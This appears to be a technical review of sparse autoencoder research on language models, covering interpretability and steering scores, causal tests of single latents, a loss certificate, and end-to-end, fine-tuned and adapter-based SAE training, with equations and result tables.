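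Interpretability was measured with SAEBench's automated score. For steering, a language model gave each output three grades from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The steering score is the harmonic mean of these grades, so an output that gets 0 on any of them scores 0 overall.

The rank correlation (Kendall's $\tau_b$) was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.159 to 0.419. If there are few ties, the SAE with the better interpretability score was also better at steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was strongest, at 0.54, for SAEs with an L0 of about 50. At L0 values of about 520 and 820 it was slightly negative, but the uncertainty ranges included zero.

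Wang and colleagues then selected latents by amplifying each one and measuring how much the average log-probability of the most likely next tokens changed. Steering with the latents that caused the largest changes improved the steering score by 52.5% over the best earlier selection method. Among these latents, the correlation between interpretability and steering score was about zero. A good label is therefore weak evidence that amplifying a latent will have a useful effect.

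Steering is also a limited test of faithfulness. It can push an activation further along a direction than ordinary text would. Success shows that the direction can produce the behaviour, but the model may normally produce it in another way.

### Are single latents causally necessary?

Removing a latent at its natural strength is a more direct test of its normal role. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* for latents that respond to one vocabulary item and its close variants. These latents are the easiest to check because removing one should obviously lower the logit of its token.

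Wherever a latent was active, they subtracted its contribution from the residual stream and let the model continue. As a control, they did the same with random latents of similar strength from the same SAE. The test covered 208 layers across seven combinations of model and SAE family. In 178 layers, removing the single-token latents lowered the logit significantly more than removing the controls.

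The effects were often small. For latents that respond to content nouns, the token's logit dropped by 0.063 on average, which lowers the odds of the token by about 6% if nothing else changes. Only 13% of these latents changed the logit by more than 0.1. For latents that respond to numbers and digits, the average drop was 0.522, and 58% changed the logit by more than 0.1. "Causally necessary" here means that removing the latent has a detectable effect, and the model can often still predict the token without it.

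Cho and colleagues' result could also be circular. They selected latents whose dictionary directions resemble the token's embedding, and removing such a direction could lower the token's logit almost automatically. To check this, they compared the latents with others equally well aligned with an embedding, and the effect remained significant in eight of nine cases.

A latent's measured effect also depends on its layer. In Gemma 2 2B, late latents had 13 to 30 times as much direct effect on the logit as early ones, but removing early latents disrupted later layers more. A test that measures only the final logit will underestimate the effect of early latents.

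The effect of removing a latent differed between SAE families. Cho and colleagues estimated the token's rank from the activation at the same layer, before and after the removal. The rank stayed within twice its original value for 96–98% of latents in LlamaScope, a public collection of SAEs for Llama models, compared with 62–71% in Gemma Scope on Gemma 2. This suggests that the rest of the activation often holds the same information as the latent.

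Part of that gap may come from the models, since the main results for the two families use different models. But within each of two Gemma models, removing BatchTopK latents also had more effect than removing Gemma Scope latents on the same tokens. Gemma Scope uses JumpReLU, which gives each latent its own activation threshold. When the researchers changed only the activation function, however, JumpReLU latents had more effect than TopK latents, so the sparsity rule alone doesn't explain the difference between the families. The training data, dictionary size or other details may matter. A causal claim about a latent in one SAE needs to be tested again in another.

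### A bound on predictive behaviour

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, propose a certificate for SAEs that gives an upper limit on the language model's expected loss on new text, calculated through the SAE. If the limit is lower than the loss from assigning every token equal probability, they count the SAE as preserving enough predictive information to certify the model.

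Let $M$ be the original model and $R(M)$ its true expected loss. The researchers first run the SAE on calibration text and collect every latent that appears among the top $k$ on any input. This set is the pool $G$. They then measure three quantities on $N$ new sequences, and with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R(M) \le \hat R(h_G) + \hat\epsilon_{\mathrm{loss}} + \Delta\,\hat\eta + \frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{2N}}\left(2\sqrt{\ln\tfrac{3}{\delta}} + \sqrt{\ln\tfrac{6}{\delta}}\right)$$

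The first term, the proxy risk, is the average loss of the model with an SAE that can use only latents in the pool. The second, the loss gap, is the average absolute difference in loss between the original model and the model with the full SAE. In the third, $\hat\eta$ is the fraction of sequences that need a latent outside the pool, and $\Delta$ is the largest possible difference in loss on a sequence. The last term allows for the limited number of test sequences and shrinks as $N$ grows.

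The original model's loss can exceed the loss of the model with the full SAE by at most the loss gap. The full and restricted SAEs behave identically unless an input needs a latent outside the pool, in which case their losses differ by at most $\Delta$. To make $\Delta$ finite, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal mix the model's predictions in equal parts with a uniform distribution. For Llama 3 8B, $\Delta$ is about 17 bits.

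| Llama 3 8B | Layer 20 | Layer 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy risk (bits) | 8.734 | 6.206 |
| Loss gap (bits) | 3.450 | 0.915 |
| Uncovered latents (bits) | 0.340 | 0.050 |
| Sampling term (bits) | 0.111 | 0.748 |
| Upper limit on the loss (bits) | 12.635 | 7.919 |
| Test sequences | 450,000 | 10,000 |
| Same most likely token with the full SAE | 36% | 67% |

Both layers pass because their totals are below the 16.97 bits that uniform guessing gives. At layers 4, 8, 12 and 16, the first three terms alone exceed 16.97 bits, so these layers would fail with any amount of test data. The uncovered latents mattered when there was little calibration text. At layer 30, cutting the calibration text from 2.24 million tokens to 0.28 million raised the fraction of uncovered sequences from 0.3% to 24.7%, which added about 4 bits.

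Passing guarantees little, since at layer 20 the model with the SAE agreed with the original on the most likely token only 36% of the time. The certificate is also much looser than a limit calculated without the SAE (about 5.5 bits at layer 30). It is mainly useful for locating the problem. Some of the error may come from the test itself, because the researchers kept only the top $k$ latents in every SAE, whether or not it was trained that way.

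The bound concerns predictive behaviour, and no term in it depends on what a latent means, so swapping all the labels in a dictionary would not change it. Two dictionaries that produce the same reconstructions have the same loss gap, even if they divide up the activation differently. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal found that assigning each latent's value to a random other latent greatly increased the loss gap, but they note that a dictionary with no interpretable latents could be just as sensitive to this.

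### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Many scores change with L0, so two SAEs with different L0 values can score differently for reasons unrelated to the training method. Karvonen and colleagues recommend training several SAEs per method, with L0 between 20 and 200, and comparing the curves of score against L0. A method that scores better at only one L0 may simply suit that level of sparsity.

Dictionary size should match as well. A larger dictionary usually reconstructs better, and it is more likely to contain a latent that matches a test concept by accident. A random baseline of the same size, as in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, shows how much of the score comes from accidental matches. The paper recommends training the baselines on the same data and with the same settings as the new SAE, and using several seeds where possible.

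The number of training tokens matters because scores keep changing during training, and some fall. A fine-tuned SAE has seen more text than the original SAE, so a gain over the original is evidence for the new objective only if the original is given the same amount of extra local training.

End-to-end training uses more compute per token than local training, because it has to run the later layers of the language model forwards and backwards at every step, whereas local training can use stored activations. If both SAEs are trained on the same number of tokens, the end-to-end SAE therefore gets more compute. Reporting results at equal tokens and at equal compute shows whether a better score comes from the objective or from a larger training budget.

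## Does training on the model's output find better features?

End-to-end training fits an SAE by minimizing the difference between the frozen model's outputs with and without the SAE. When Braun and colleagues tried this on GPT-2 small in 2024, their SAEs needed about half as many active latents as local SAEs, or fewer, for a similar increase in loss. It is harder to show that those latents are closer to the features the model uses, because an SAE can learn to produce the right outputs through a different computation from the one the model normally performs.

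### The method

Each training step has four parts:

1. The original model processes a passage and produces activations at the chosen layer and output probabilities $y$.
2. The SAE encodes and decodes the activation $x$ at every token, and its output $\hat{x}$ replaces $x$.
3. The model's later layers process $\hat{x}$ and produce new output probabilities $\hat{y}$.
4. The training program compares $\hat{y}$ with $y$, sends the gradient back through the later layers, and updates only the SAE's weights.

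The later layers include attention, so an error at one token can change the predictions at later tokens, and the loss includes those changes. Training on the model's output therefore requires whole passages with their tokens in order, whereas local training can use stored activations shuffled together from many documents.

Braun and colleagues compared three losses. In the notation used so far, with $z$ for the SAE's code, they are

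$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{local}} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \phi \lVert z \rVert_1$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL only}} = \mathrm{KL}(\hat{y}, y) + \phi \lVert z \rVert_1$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL + later}} = \mathrm{KL}(\hat{y}, y) + \phi \lVert z \rVert_1 + \frac{\beta}{L-\ell} \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L-1} \lVert \hat{a}_k - a_k \rVert_2^2$$

Here $\phi$ sets the strength of the sparsity penalty, $\ell$ is the SAE's layer and $L$ is the number of layers. The vectors $a_k$ and $\hat{a}_k$ are the activations at a later layer $k$ without and with the SAE, and $\beta$ sets the weight on the difference between them. Neither end-to-end loss includes the reconstruction error at the SAE's own layer, so the SAE can drop information that the model doesn't use later.

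For small errors, a standard approximation makes the difference from local training explicit. Consider the prediction at one token, with $\delta = \hat{x} - x$. Let $J$ be the Jacobian of the logits, the matrix of derivatives that gives how each logit changes with each coordinate of $x$. Then

$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,(J\delta)^\top \left(\mathrm{diag}(y) - y y^\top\right) (J\delta)$$

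Squared error weights every direction of $\delta$ equally, while the KL term depends only on the change in the logits, $J\delta$. In the earlier example with variances of 9 and 1, end-to-end training would therefore keep the low-variance direction. The drawback is that the KL term does not penalize the SAE's errors in directions that leave the logits unchanged.

### Results in GPT-2 small

Braun and colleagues trained SAEs on the residual stream before layers 2, 6 and 10, counting from zero. Each SAE had 46,080 latents, or 60 per coordinate of the stream. They trained each one on 400,000 samples of 1,024 tokens from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. The table gives the L0 of SAEs with roughly similar increases in loss, shown in brackets.

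| Layer | Local | KL only | KL and later layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 73.5 (0.016) | 33.4 (0.020) | 36.2 (0.015) |
| 6 | 69.4 (0.145) | 27.5 (0.144) | 36.8 (0.125) |
| 10 | 162.7 (0.122) | 62.3 (0.131) | 70.2 (0.144) |

The SAEs being compared are only loosely matched. At layer 10, the SAE with later-layer terms had less than half the L0 of the local SAE, but its loss increase was 18% higher.

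At a similar L0, the end-to-end SAEs also increased the loss less than local SAEs did. At layer 6, for L0 between 50 and 300, both end-to-end versions had less than 45% of the local SAE's loss increase. The gain looks smaller at layer 10, where a local SAE with an L0 of 74.9 raised the loss by 0.202. The end-to-end SAEs closest to it in L0 had 65% and 71% of that increase, with slightly fewer active latents.

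End-to-end training took 2 to 3.5 times as long as local training. At layer 6, it took about 11 hours 20 minutes on one GPU, compared with 4 hours 45 minutes. But the extra compute doesn't seem to explain the better results. Doubling the local SAE's training data, which should roughly equalize the runtimes, did not noticeably improve its trade-off between L0 and loss increase, and neither did enlarging its dictionary to 76,800 latents. Braun and colleagues also chose most of their training settings to suit local SAEs, which put the end-to-end SAEs at a disadvantage.

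End-to-end training can require much more compute in other setups. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, gives the example of training six SAEs at a model's middle layer. End-to-end training needs four times the compute because of its extra forward and backward passes. Local training can stop halfway through the model, which saves another factor of two, and all six local SAEs can share one set of activations. Together, these differences mean that end-to-end training can use up to 48 times as much compute to run the language model.

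The end-to-end SAEs also used fewer different latents over the whole dataset. At layer 6, about 26,000 of the local SAE's latents were active at least once on a sample of 500,000 tokens, compared with 22,000 for the SAE trained with KL only and 15,000 for the one trained with later-layer terms as well. This is weaker evidence for the new losses, because a higher learning rate also reduced the number of latents in use for every type of SAE.

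### What the latents look like

Better predictions would be of little help if the latents became harder to understand, so Braun and colleagues computed automated interpretability scores for about 200 latents from each SAE. They compared SAEs trained with later-layer terms to local SAEs. Positive numbers mean the end-to-end SAE scored higher, and the brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

| Layer | Difference at similar L0 | Difference at similar loss increase |
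|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.01 (−0.07 to 0.04) | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.13) |
| 6 | −0.01 (−0.07 to 0.05) | 0.10 (0.05 to 0.16) |
| 10 | 0.03 (−0.03 to 0.08) | 0.02 (−0.03 to 0.08) |

The advantage at layers 2 and 6 appears only when the end-to-end SAE has a much lower L0, so it probably comes from the extra sparsity. At equal L0, the labels are about equally good. Since automated scores can't distinguish trained models from random ones, this result is weak evidence about whether the model uses the latents.

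The dictionaries differed in ways that fit the theory. In one group of related latents at layer 6, the local SAE had separate latents for "by" in different phrases, such as "led by", "stop by" and "killed by", while the end-to-end SAE had latents for "by" or "from" across many contexts. The end-to-end SAE's dictionary directions were also less tightly clustered, as expected if it split features less.

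In another group, though, the end-to-end SAE had 48 latents and the local one had 2. These latents responded mostly to the marker between documents and to line breaks. Distinctions that look redundant to a person may affect the model's predictions, or the SAE may be using these latents for something else.

The clearest case of wasted capacity is in layer 10. The local SAE had a cluster of 593 latents that pointed partly away from the activations' highest-variance direction, while the end-to-end SAE had only 2 latents in the same region. Replacing the value along that direction with one from another passage, at every token except the first, changed the output by a KL divergence of only 0.01. The local SAE had therefore devoted these latents to something of little use to the model, but they were only about 2% of the latents it used.

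### Does the SAE reach the output by another route?

The main objection to end-to-end training is that a model can produce the same output from different internal states. Braun and colleagues found signs of this in their KL-only SAEs. At every later layer, the activations were much further from the originals than with a local SAE, even though the loss increased by about the same amount.

Part of this error comes from scale. Excluding the first token, the KL-only SAE's output was on average 31% as long as the original activation at layer 6 and 15% as long at layer 10. GPT-2 still works with these shorter vectors because it normalises the residual stream before each component uses it. But the shortening changes the balance between components. If a layer after layer 6 adds a vector a tenth as long as the original stream, that vector is about a third as long as the shortened stream. Correcting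 for length removed much of the error, but the KL-only SAE still had the largest error at later layers.

Two KL-only SAEs trained from different seeds learned quite different directions, although their loss increases were similar. Local SAEs and those with later-layer terms learned much more similar directions across seeds. If several different dictionaries give equally good outputs, we can't tell from the outputs which one, if any, matches the model's features.

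Karvonen's experiments on Gemma 2 2B also suggest that an activation can change a lot with little effect on the model's output. Fine-tuning an SAE on KL divergence alone gave almost the same loss on held-out text as fine-tuning it on both KL divergence and squared error, but the reconstructions were much worse.

The later-layer terms are meant to prevent this, and they appear to remove most of the detour with a modest loss of sparsity. At layer 6, they raised L0 from 27.5 to 36.8, slightly reduced the loss increase, and brought the errors at later layers down almost to the level of a local SAE's. The SAE's output at layer 6 was still only 56% as long as the original, so the terms did not simply turn end-to-end training back into local training.

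They also bring back some of the problem with squared error. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so an error at layer 6 passes into all the later activations unless a later layer cancels it. Training therefore rewards the SAE for reconstructing large, frequent patterns even if they hardly affect the output. Braun and colleagues acknowledge that the terms may encourage the SAE to learn less important features. The right value of $\beta$ is also unclear. Braun and colleagues used 2.5 at layers 2 and 6 but 0.05 at layer 10, and did not search widely for better settings.

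Matching later activations doesn't guarantee matching steps either, but the later-layer terms would penalise the shortcut in the invented "erosion" example. There, the SAE itself combined "river" with "bank" and sent the result straight to the output, so the neuron that normally combines them never fired. Suppose this neuron adds its value to the third coordinate of the stream. When both conditions hold, the stream after that layer is (1, 1, 1) in the original model and (0, 0, 1) with the SAE. Over the four possible inputs, the squared error at this layer averages 1.

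If the layer also erases the first two coordinates after using them, the stream is (0, 0, 1) in both cases. The later-layer error is then zero for every input, although the neuron still never fires with the SAE in place. The terms compare the stream only between layers, so they do not detect a shortcut that starts and ends between two comparisons.

### Unusual regions of activation space

If end-to-end training finds the directions most important to the model's computation, moving an activation along one of them should change the output a lot. Lee and Heimersheim tested this at layer 6 of GPT-2 small, using SAEs from Braun and colleagues with an L0 of about 30. They chose latents that were inactive in a passage, added those latents' directions to real activations at various strengths, and used KL divergence to measure how much the output changed.

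The KL-only latents had the smallest effect of the three types. When the push was small, local latents had more effect than those trained with later-layer terms, but the gap narrowed as the push grew. All three types had more effect than uniformly random directions.

Lee and Heimersheim also lengthened and shortened each SAE's error vector. With local SAEs, the KL divergence grew roughly as it did for realistic random perturbations, but with end-to-end SAEs it stayed low until the error reached a length of about 50, then rose steeply. For comparison, two real activations at this layer are about 82 apart on average. The end-to-end SAEs had apparently learned to make large errors in directions where the model's output changes little for some distance.

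In an earlier write-up of the experiments, Lee and Heimersheim suggest that KL-only SAEs keep the KL divergence low by exploiting space outside the region that activations normally occupy. Their evidence is that the KL-only directions are spread more evenly through the space, while real activations vary mostly along certain directions. They leave open whether the later-layer version does the same.

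The hypothesis is plausible, but these experiments don't settle it. Lee and Heimersheim point out that comparing SAEs at the same L0 may be unfair, since end-to-end SAEs explain more of the model's performance at that L0. Switching on an inactive latent also doesn't test what it does when it is normally active. In addition, later layers normalise length, so a push of fixed size has less effect on a full-length activation than on the shortened ones that KL-only SAEs output. The test may therefore understate what these SAEs' latents do when the SAE is in place. Even so, that would be little evidence that the latents describe the original model well, because it works with full-length activations.

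Moving activations outside their normal region isn't necessarily harmful. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that SAE reconstructions and several other interventions produced activations distributed differently from natural ones. They call a change $v$ harmless to the later computation $\psi$ if $\psi(x + v) = \psi(x)$ for all the relevant activations $x$. A change becomes a problem if it activates a hidden pathway, a computation that natural inputs do not trigger. Whether a change is harmful also depends on the claim being made, because a change that has no effect on the final output can still mislead someone studying a layer in between.

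Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether optimisation finds hidden pathways. They planted pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters and made sure they were silent on every ordinary test prompt. They then used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that copying the value along it from one prompt to another changes the model's answer. Like a KL-only SAE, this method learns directions from their effect on the output, though it is not itself an SAE.

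On a task about choosing "he" or "she", 81–100% of its successes relied mainly on the planted pathways when these pushed individual neurons outside their normal range. In GPT-2, adding a penalty for unnatural activations at later layers reduced that share from nearly all successes to under 5%, which supports the reasoning behind the later-layer terms. On this task, the distance between the edited activation and its natural neighbours at the edited layer was worse than chance at identifying the false successes. Checking that an SAE's output looks normal at its own layer is therefore a poor substitute for checking its effects at later layers.

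Whether unmodified models contain such pathways is a separate question. In GPT-2 and Pythia, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on individual neurons behaving unnaturally. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B, where the figure was about 30% for subject–verb agreement when the search was barred from using the direction the model really uses. Pathways made of unusual combinations of normal neuron values are harder to detect, so these numbers could be too low. An SAE also has thousands of directions to adjust instead of one, so it has more ways to find a shortcut. No comparable count exists for SAEs trained end to end.

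### Is it fair to train on the test measure?

Researchers often judge SAEs by how much they increase the model's loss, and end-to-end training optimises nearly the same thing. By Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target, so loss increase may be a poor way to judge SAEs trained end-to-end. Braun and colleagues reply that interpretability research should prefer explanations that account for more of a network's performance. If so, it is right to optimise for the performance explained.

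This is a good answer if the aim is to replace activations with a few latents while changing the model's predictions as little as possible. Loss increase directly measures success at that aim. Braun and colleagues measured it on a separate sample of text and found a real improvement in output faithfulness.

Training only on the model's output is a poor way to find the features that the model uses. The paper's KL-only SAE explained as much performance as the local SAE with 27.5 active latents instead of 69.4, but it was worse at reproducing the activations in every later layer. The KL-only SAE is the better explanation by the paper's stated criterion, yet the paper still adds a loss term that penalizes later-layer error. Once the SAE is trained to reduce that error, a low value is no longer independent evidence that the model is following its usual steps. A stronger claim about features needs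 support from a test that the SAE was not trained on.

Braun and colleagues added one such test in the conference version of their paper, using four kinds of sentence that require subject–verb agreement. For each kind, they measured how much the model preferred the correct verb form with the SAE inserted, as a percentage of its normal preference. A score of 100% means no change, and a score above 100% means the SAE made the model more confident than usual. Averaging the distance from 100% over the four kinds of sentence, for SAEs with similar L0, gives the following:

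| Layer | Local | KL only | KL and later layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.1 | 4.4 |
| 6 | 4.8 | 2.7 | 7.9 |
| 10 | 16.4 | 7.0 | 8.8 |

Braun and colleagues conclude that end-to-end training had no obvious benefit on these tasks. That seems fair for the version with later-layer terms, which came closer to 100% than the local SAE in only 5 of 12 comparisons. The KL-only version came closer in 8 of 12. When Braun and colleagues matched SAEs by loss increase instead, the KL-only version's lead over local SAEs disappeared at layer 2 and shrank by more than half at layer 10, but stayed about the same at layer 6.

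They also kept only the latents with the largest effects on the task and held the rest at their average values. At layer 6, the KL-only SAE needed fewer latents to score well than the other two types, which were about equal. This suggests that KL-only training can concentrate a behaviour into fewer latents. But the score still depends only on the output, so the KL-only SAE could score well by reaching the right output through inaccurate later activations.

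### Do the gains hold on larger models?

Karvonen trained TopK SAEs with about 65,000 latents end to end on Gemma 2 2B, which is about 20 times the size of GPT-2 small. Training used 500 million tokens. The loss combined KL divergence with squared error at the SAE's own layer, so the experiment did not test the later-layer terms.

The gain depended on sparsity. With 160 active latents per token, an SAE trained only on squared error increased the model's loss by the same amount as the end-to-end one, or slightly less. In GPT-2 small, however, the end-to-end SAEs had a large advantage across a range of sparsities that included 160 active latents. Karvonen suggests that squared error may be good enough when many latents are active, and that training on passages in order may have affected the results.

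The sparsity rule could also matter. Braun and colleagues used an L1 penalty, which makes local SAEs underestimate their latents' activations. TopK avoids this shrinkage. Some of the improvement in GPT-2 small may therefore have come from correcting shrinkage rather than from finding different features. A comparison that changed only the sparsity rule would help to separate these two effects.

On Gemma 2 2B, the end-to-end SAEs also scored lower on several SAEBench tests, including RAVEL, than SAEs with a similar loss increase that were trained on the model's outputs for only the last 5% of training.

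## Can a short fine-tune replace end-to-end training?

A short fine-tune can mostly replace end-to-end training for reducing the loss increase. Karvonen trained SAEs locally and compared the model's outputs only during the last 25 million tokens. This matched or beat end-to-end training on the same amount of text at most sparsity levels. Whether the latents improve is much less clear, because some scores on other tests rose and others fell.

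### The recipe

The first phase is ordinary local training. In the second phase, the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mathrm{MSE} + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\right), \qquad \alpha = \frac{\mathrm{MSE}}{\mathrm{KL} + 10^{-8}}$$

The training program recalculates $\alpha$ for every batch. The tiny constant only prevents division by zero. The learning rate starts at 0.00005 and falls steadily to zero. SAE training usually takes 250 million to 5 billion tokens, so the second phase is 0.5–10% of the total.

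The weight $\alpha$ is needed because the two losses have very different sizes. In Karvonen's experiments, squared error was 50 to 1,000 times as large as KL divergence, depending on the model, the layer and whether the activations were normalised. If a batch has a squared error of 60 and a KL divergence of 0.2, simply adding them would make KL 0.3% of the total, and it would have almost no effect on training. With $\alpha$ = 60 / 0.2 = 300, the loss is ½ × (60 + 300 × 0.2) = 60. If the next batch has a squared error of 66 and a KL divergence of 0.3, $\alpha$ falls to 66 / 0.3 = 220 and the loss is 66.

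The loss always equals the squared error, but the KL term still affects training because the program treats $\alpha$ as a constant when it computes the gradient. Suppose a small change to the SAE's weights would raise the first batch's squared error by 1%, from 60 to 60.6, and lower its KL divergence by 2%, from 0.2 to 0.196. With $\alpha$ held at 300, the loss falls from 60 to ½ × (60.6 + 58.8) = 59.7, so training with the new loss would tend to make this change. Local training would not, because the squared error rises.

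Other settings still work because the loss stays the same size. For example, if a ReLU SAE's sparsity penalty adds 15 to a squared error of 60, that ratio stays the same after the switch. L0 still drifted a little, so Karvonen raised or lowered the penalty by 0.1% at each step to correct it. Squared error stays in the loss to keep the reconstructions accurate.

In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) used a version of this recipe on a few of their SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models. Their loss is $(\mathrm{MSE} + \alpha\beta\,\mathrm{KL})/(1+\beta)$, where $\beta$ sets the relative weight of KL. Setting $\beta$ to 1 gives Karvonen's loss, and setting it to 0 gives local training. They do not report separate results for the fine-tuned SAEs, so their work shows that the recipe is practical on newer models but not how much it helped.

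### What the short version saves

For a single SAE, end-to-end training needs about four times as much language-model compute per token as local training. If only 5% of tokens use end-to-end training, the average language-model compute per token is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 4 = 1.15 times that of local training. Wall-clock time falls by a smaller fraction than language-model compute, because running and updating the SAE takes the same time in both methods.

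A short fine-tune saves more compute when researchers train several SAEs at once, because the SAEs can share activations during local training. In Karvonen's example of six SAEs, end-to-end training takes up to 48 times as much compute as local training. Using it on only 5% of tokens lowers that maximum to 0.95 + 0.05 × 48 = 3.35 times, a 93% reduction.

The short version also allows researchers to shuffle activations for most of the training, which usually gives better SAEs.

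### How well it works

Karvonen compared the recipe with end-to-end training on Gemma 2 2B, using the same total number of tokens for both. With 40, 80 or 160 active latents per token, the recipe matched or beat end-to-end training in about half the time. On the much smaller Pythia-160M, the recipe also did slightly better than end-to-end training in half the time, for an SAE with 80 active latents.

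Overall, fine-tuning reduced the loss increase by 20–50%. An SAE that had raised the model's loss by 0.10 would now raise it by 0.05 to 0.08.

End-to-end training did better only in the sparsest setting, with 20 active latents. The fine-tuned SAE was still improving when training stopped, so more tokens or a different learning rate might close the gap. But the choice of latents may also matter more when the SAE can use so few, and a short fine-tune, which starts with the latents from local training, may not have time to replace them.

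Karvonen's end-to-end SAEs used squared error at their own layer instead of the later-layer terms used by Braun and colleagues. The results therefore don't show whether a fine-tune can also replace Braun and colleagues' version of end-to-end training.

### Adapting the model instead

In *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025) instead froze the SAE and trained the language model to work better with it. The loss was the KL divergence from the original model's outputs.

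They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves each weight matrix $W_0$ as it is and adds a small trainable correction:

$$W = W_0 + AB$$

$A$ has $r$ columns and $B$ has $r$ rows, where $r$ is called the rank. A 2,304 × 2,304 matrix has 5.3 million entries, but a rank-2 correction to it has only 9,216 trainable numbers.

With Gemma Scope SAEs, 15 million tokens of this training reduced the loss increase by 30–55%. The percentage reduction was greater for sparser SAEs, smaller dictionaries and larger models, possibly because their loss increases were larger to begin with. The loss got worse on 37% of tokens.

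Adapting the model was also faster than end-to-end training. On Gemma 2 2B, the adapted model reached a cross-entropy of 2.57 in 12 hours, while an end-to-end SAE took 243 hours. On Llama 3.2 1B, the adapted model reached 2.70 in 70 hours, while the end-to-end SAE took 156 hours. However, the end-to-end SAE eventually reached 2.67, which the adapted model never did. Chen and colleagues trained the end-to-end SAEs with KL alone and did not tune the learning rate for them, so a better setup might narrow the gap.

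The main objection is that the SAE now describes a different model. Chen and colleagues accept that this rules out some uses, but reply that inserting any SAE already changes the model, and their method brings the outputs closer to the original. Later activations also moved slightly closer to the original ones, so the adapted model did not show the problem Braun and colleagues saw with KL-only SAEs, where outputs stay close to the original but later activations do not.

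This is a good defence of output faithfulness, but it doesn't show what the latents do in the original model. Suppose an SAE has no latent for whether the subject of a sentence is plural. An adapted layer could learn to predict this from other latents, such as one for words about crowds. The verb would then usually be correct, and a researcher who removed the crowd latent would see the model make more agreement errors, even though the original model may never use crowd words to choose the verb's form.

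Another problem is that adapters placed before the SAE change the activation that the SAE describes. Chen and colleagues avoided this with Gemma Scope by adapting only the layers after the SAE, since changing earlier layers could also have changed L0. They adapted every layer with TopK SAEs, where L0 is fixed.

The adapters also did little harm to the models' general abilities, as measured by MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. Without the SAE inserted, the adapted Gemma 2 2B scored 50.0%, compared with 49.3% for the original, while Gemma 2 9B dropped from 70.0% to 68.8%. However, the adapted models could get similar scores to the originals while using different computations.

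In Karvonen's tests, fine-tuning the SAE worked slightly better than adapting every layer of the model and much better than adapting only the layers after the SAE, so there is little reason to adapt the model when using a single SAE.

Adapters may be more useful when researchers insert many SAEs at once, where errors build up quickly. Adaptation cut the cross-entropy of Llama 3.1 8B from 7.83 to 2.78 with seven SAEs inserted, and from 3.55 to 2.45 with three. Karvonen compared the methods with only one SAE inserted.

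### Do these methods all fix the same error?

Karvonen suggests that local training leaves one common, easily corrected error, which each of these methods removes. One piece of evidence is that adding a small linear layer or a small MLP after the SAE achieved about 60% of the gain from fine-tuning, but adding either one to an already fine-tuned SAE brought almost no further improvement.

For the linear layer, this is weaker evidence than it seems. The layer multiplies the SAE's output by a matrix, and changing the decoder's weights and bias can produce exactly the same result:

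$$(I + UV)(W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}) = \left[(I+UV)W_{\mathrm{dec}}\right]z + (I+UV)\,b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

Here $UV$ is the linear layer's low-rank correction. Fine-tuning the whole SAE could already make any correction the layer can, so we should expect little extra gain from adding the layer, whether the error is simple or not.

A rank-2 adapter on the SAE's own weights captured more than half of the gain from full fine-tuning. For an encoder with 65,536 latents and 2,304 inputs, such an adapter has less than 0.1% as many trainable parameters as the full matrix. Chen and colleagues found something similar when they adapted the language model instead of the SAE. Adapting only the first layer after the SAE gave 88% of the improvement from adapting all the later layers.

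Fine-tuning only the decoder can also have a large effect. In *ScopeSAE*, Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied an SAE that works on a different layer of the model for each token. They froze its encoder and fine-tuned its decoder on squared error and KL divergence, which reduced the KL divergence from 495 to 98. Before fine-tuning, the SAE lowered the model's loss by 0.20 because it made the correct next token more likely than the original model did. After fine-tuning, it raised the loss by 0.07. This SAE is unusual, so the result may not carry over to ordinary ones.

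It is surprising that a linear correction helps at all. If the latents' values are fixed, the decoder with the lowest squared error is a linear regression that predicts the activation from the latents. That decoder would still be the best if the loss gave extra weight to directions that matter more to the output, as long as the weights were the same for every token. A linear correction should therefore help only if one of these assumptions fails.

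Local training may have stopped before it found the best decoder. Some of the gain might then come from completing that optimization, which better local training could do without the model's outputs. Karvonen found that lowering the learning rate during fine-tuning was important, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. Alternatively, the importance of a direction may change from token to token, or the errors may be too large for a fixed weighting to describe their effects. In either case, the model's outputs provide information that squared error can't. Fitting the decoder by regression first, and then fine-tuning it on KL, would help tell these explanations apart.

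Fine-tuning removed 20–50% of the loss increase, so a single simple error, if there is one, accounts for only part of it.

### Do the latents improve?

A smaller increase in the model's loss is not enough to show that the latents are better. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, SAEs with random, frozen dictionary directions changed the model's loss and KL divergence about as much as fully trained SAEs did.

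Karvonen therefore also used SAEBench. The first two rows of this table show how scores changed when Karvonen fine-tuned existing SAEs for Gemma 2 2B on another 15 million tokens. The last row compares end-to-end SAEs with locally trained and fine-tuned ones.

| SAE | RAVEL | SCR | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, fine-tuned | Higher | Lower | Lower |
| TopK, fine-tuned | Lower | Higher | Higher |
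| TopK, end-to-end | Lower | Lower | Lower |

Fine-tuning also substantially improved sparse probing for ReLU SAEs. For TopK SAEs, the changes were smaller and less consistent.

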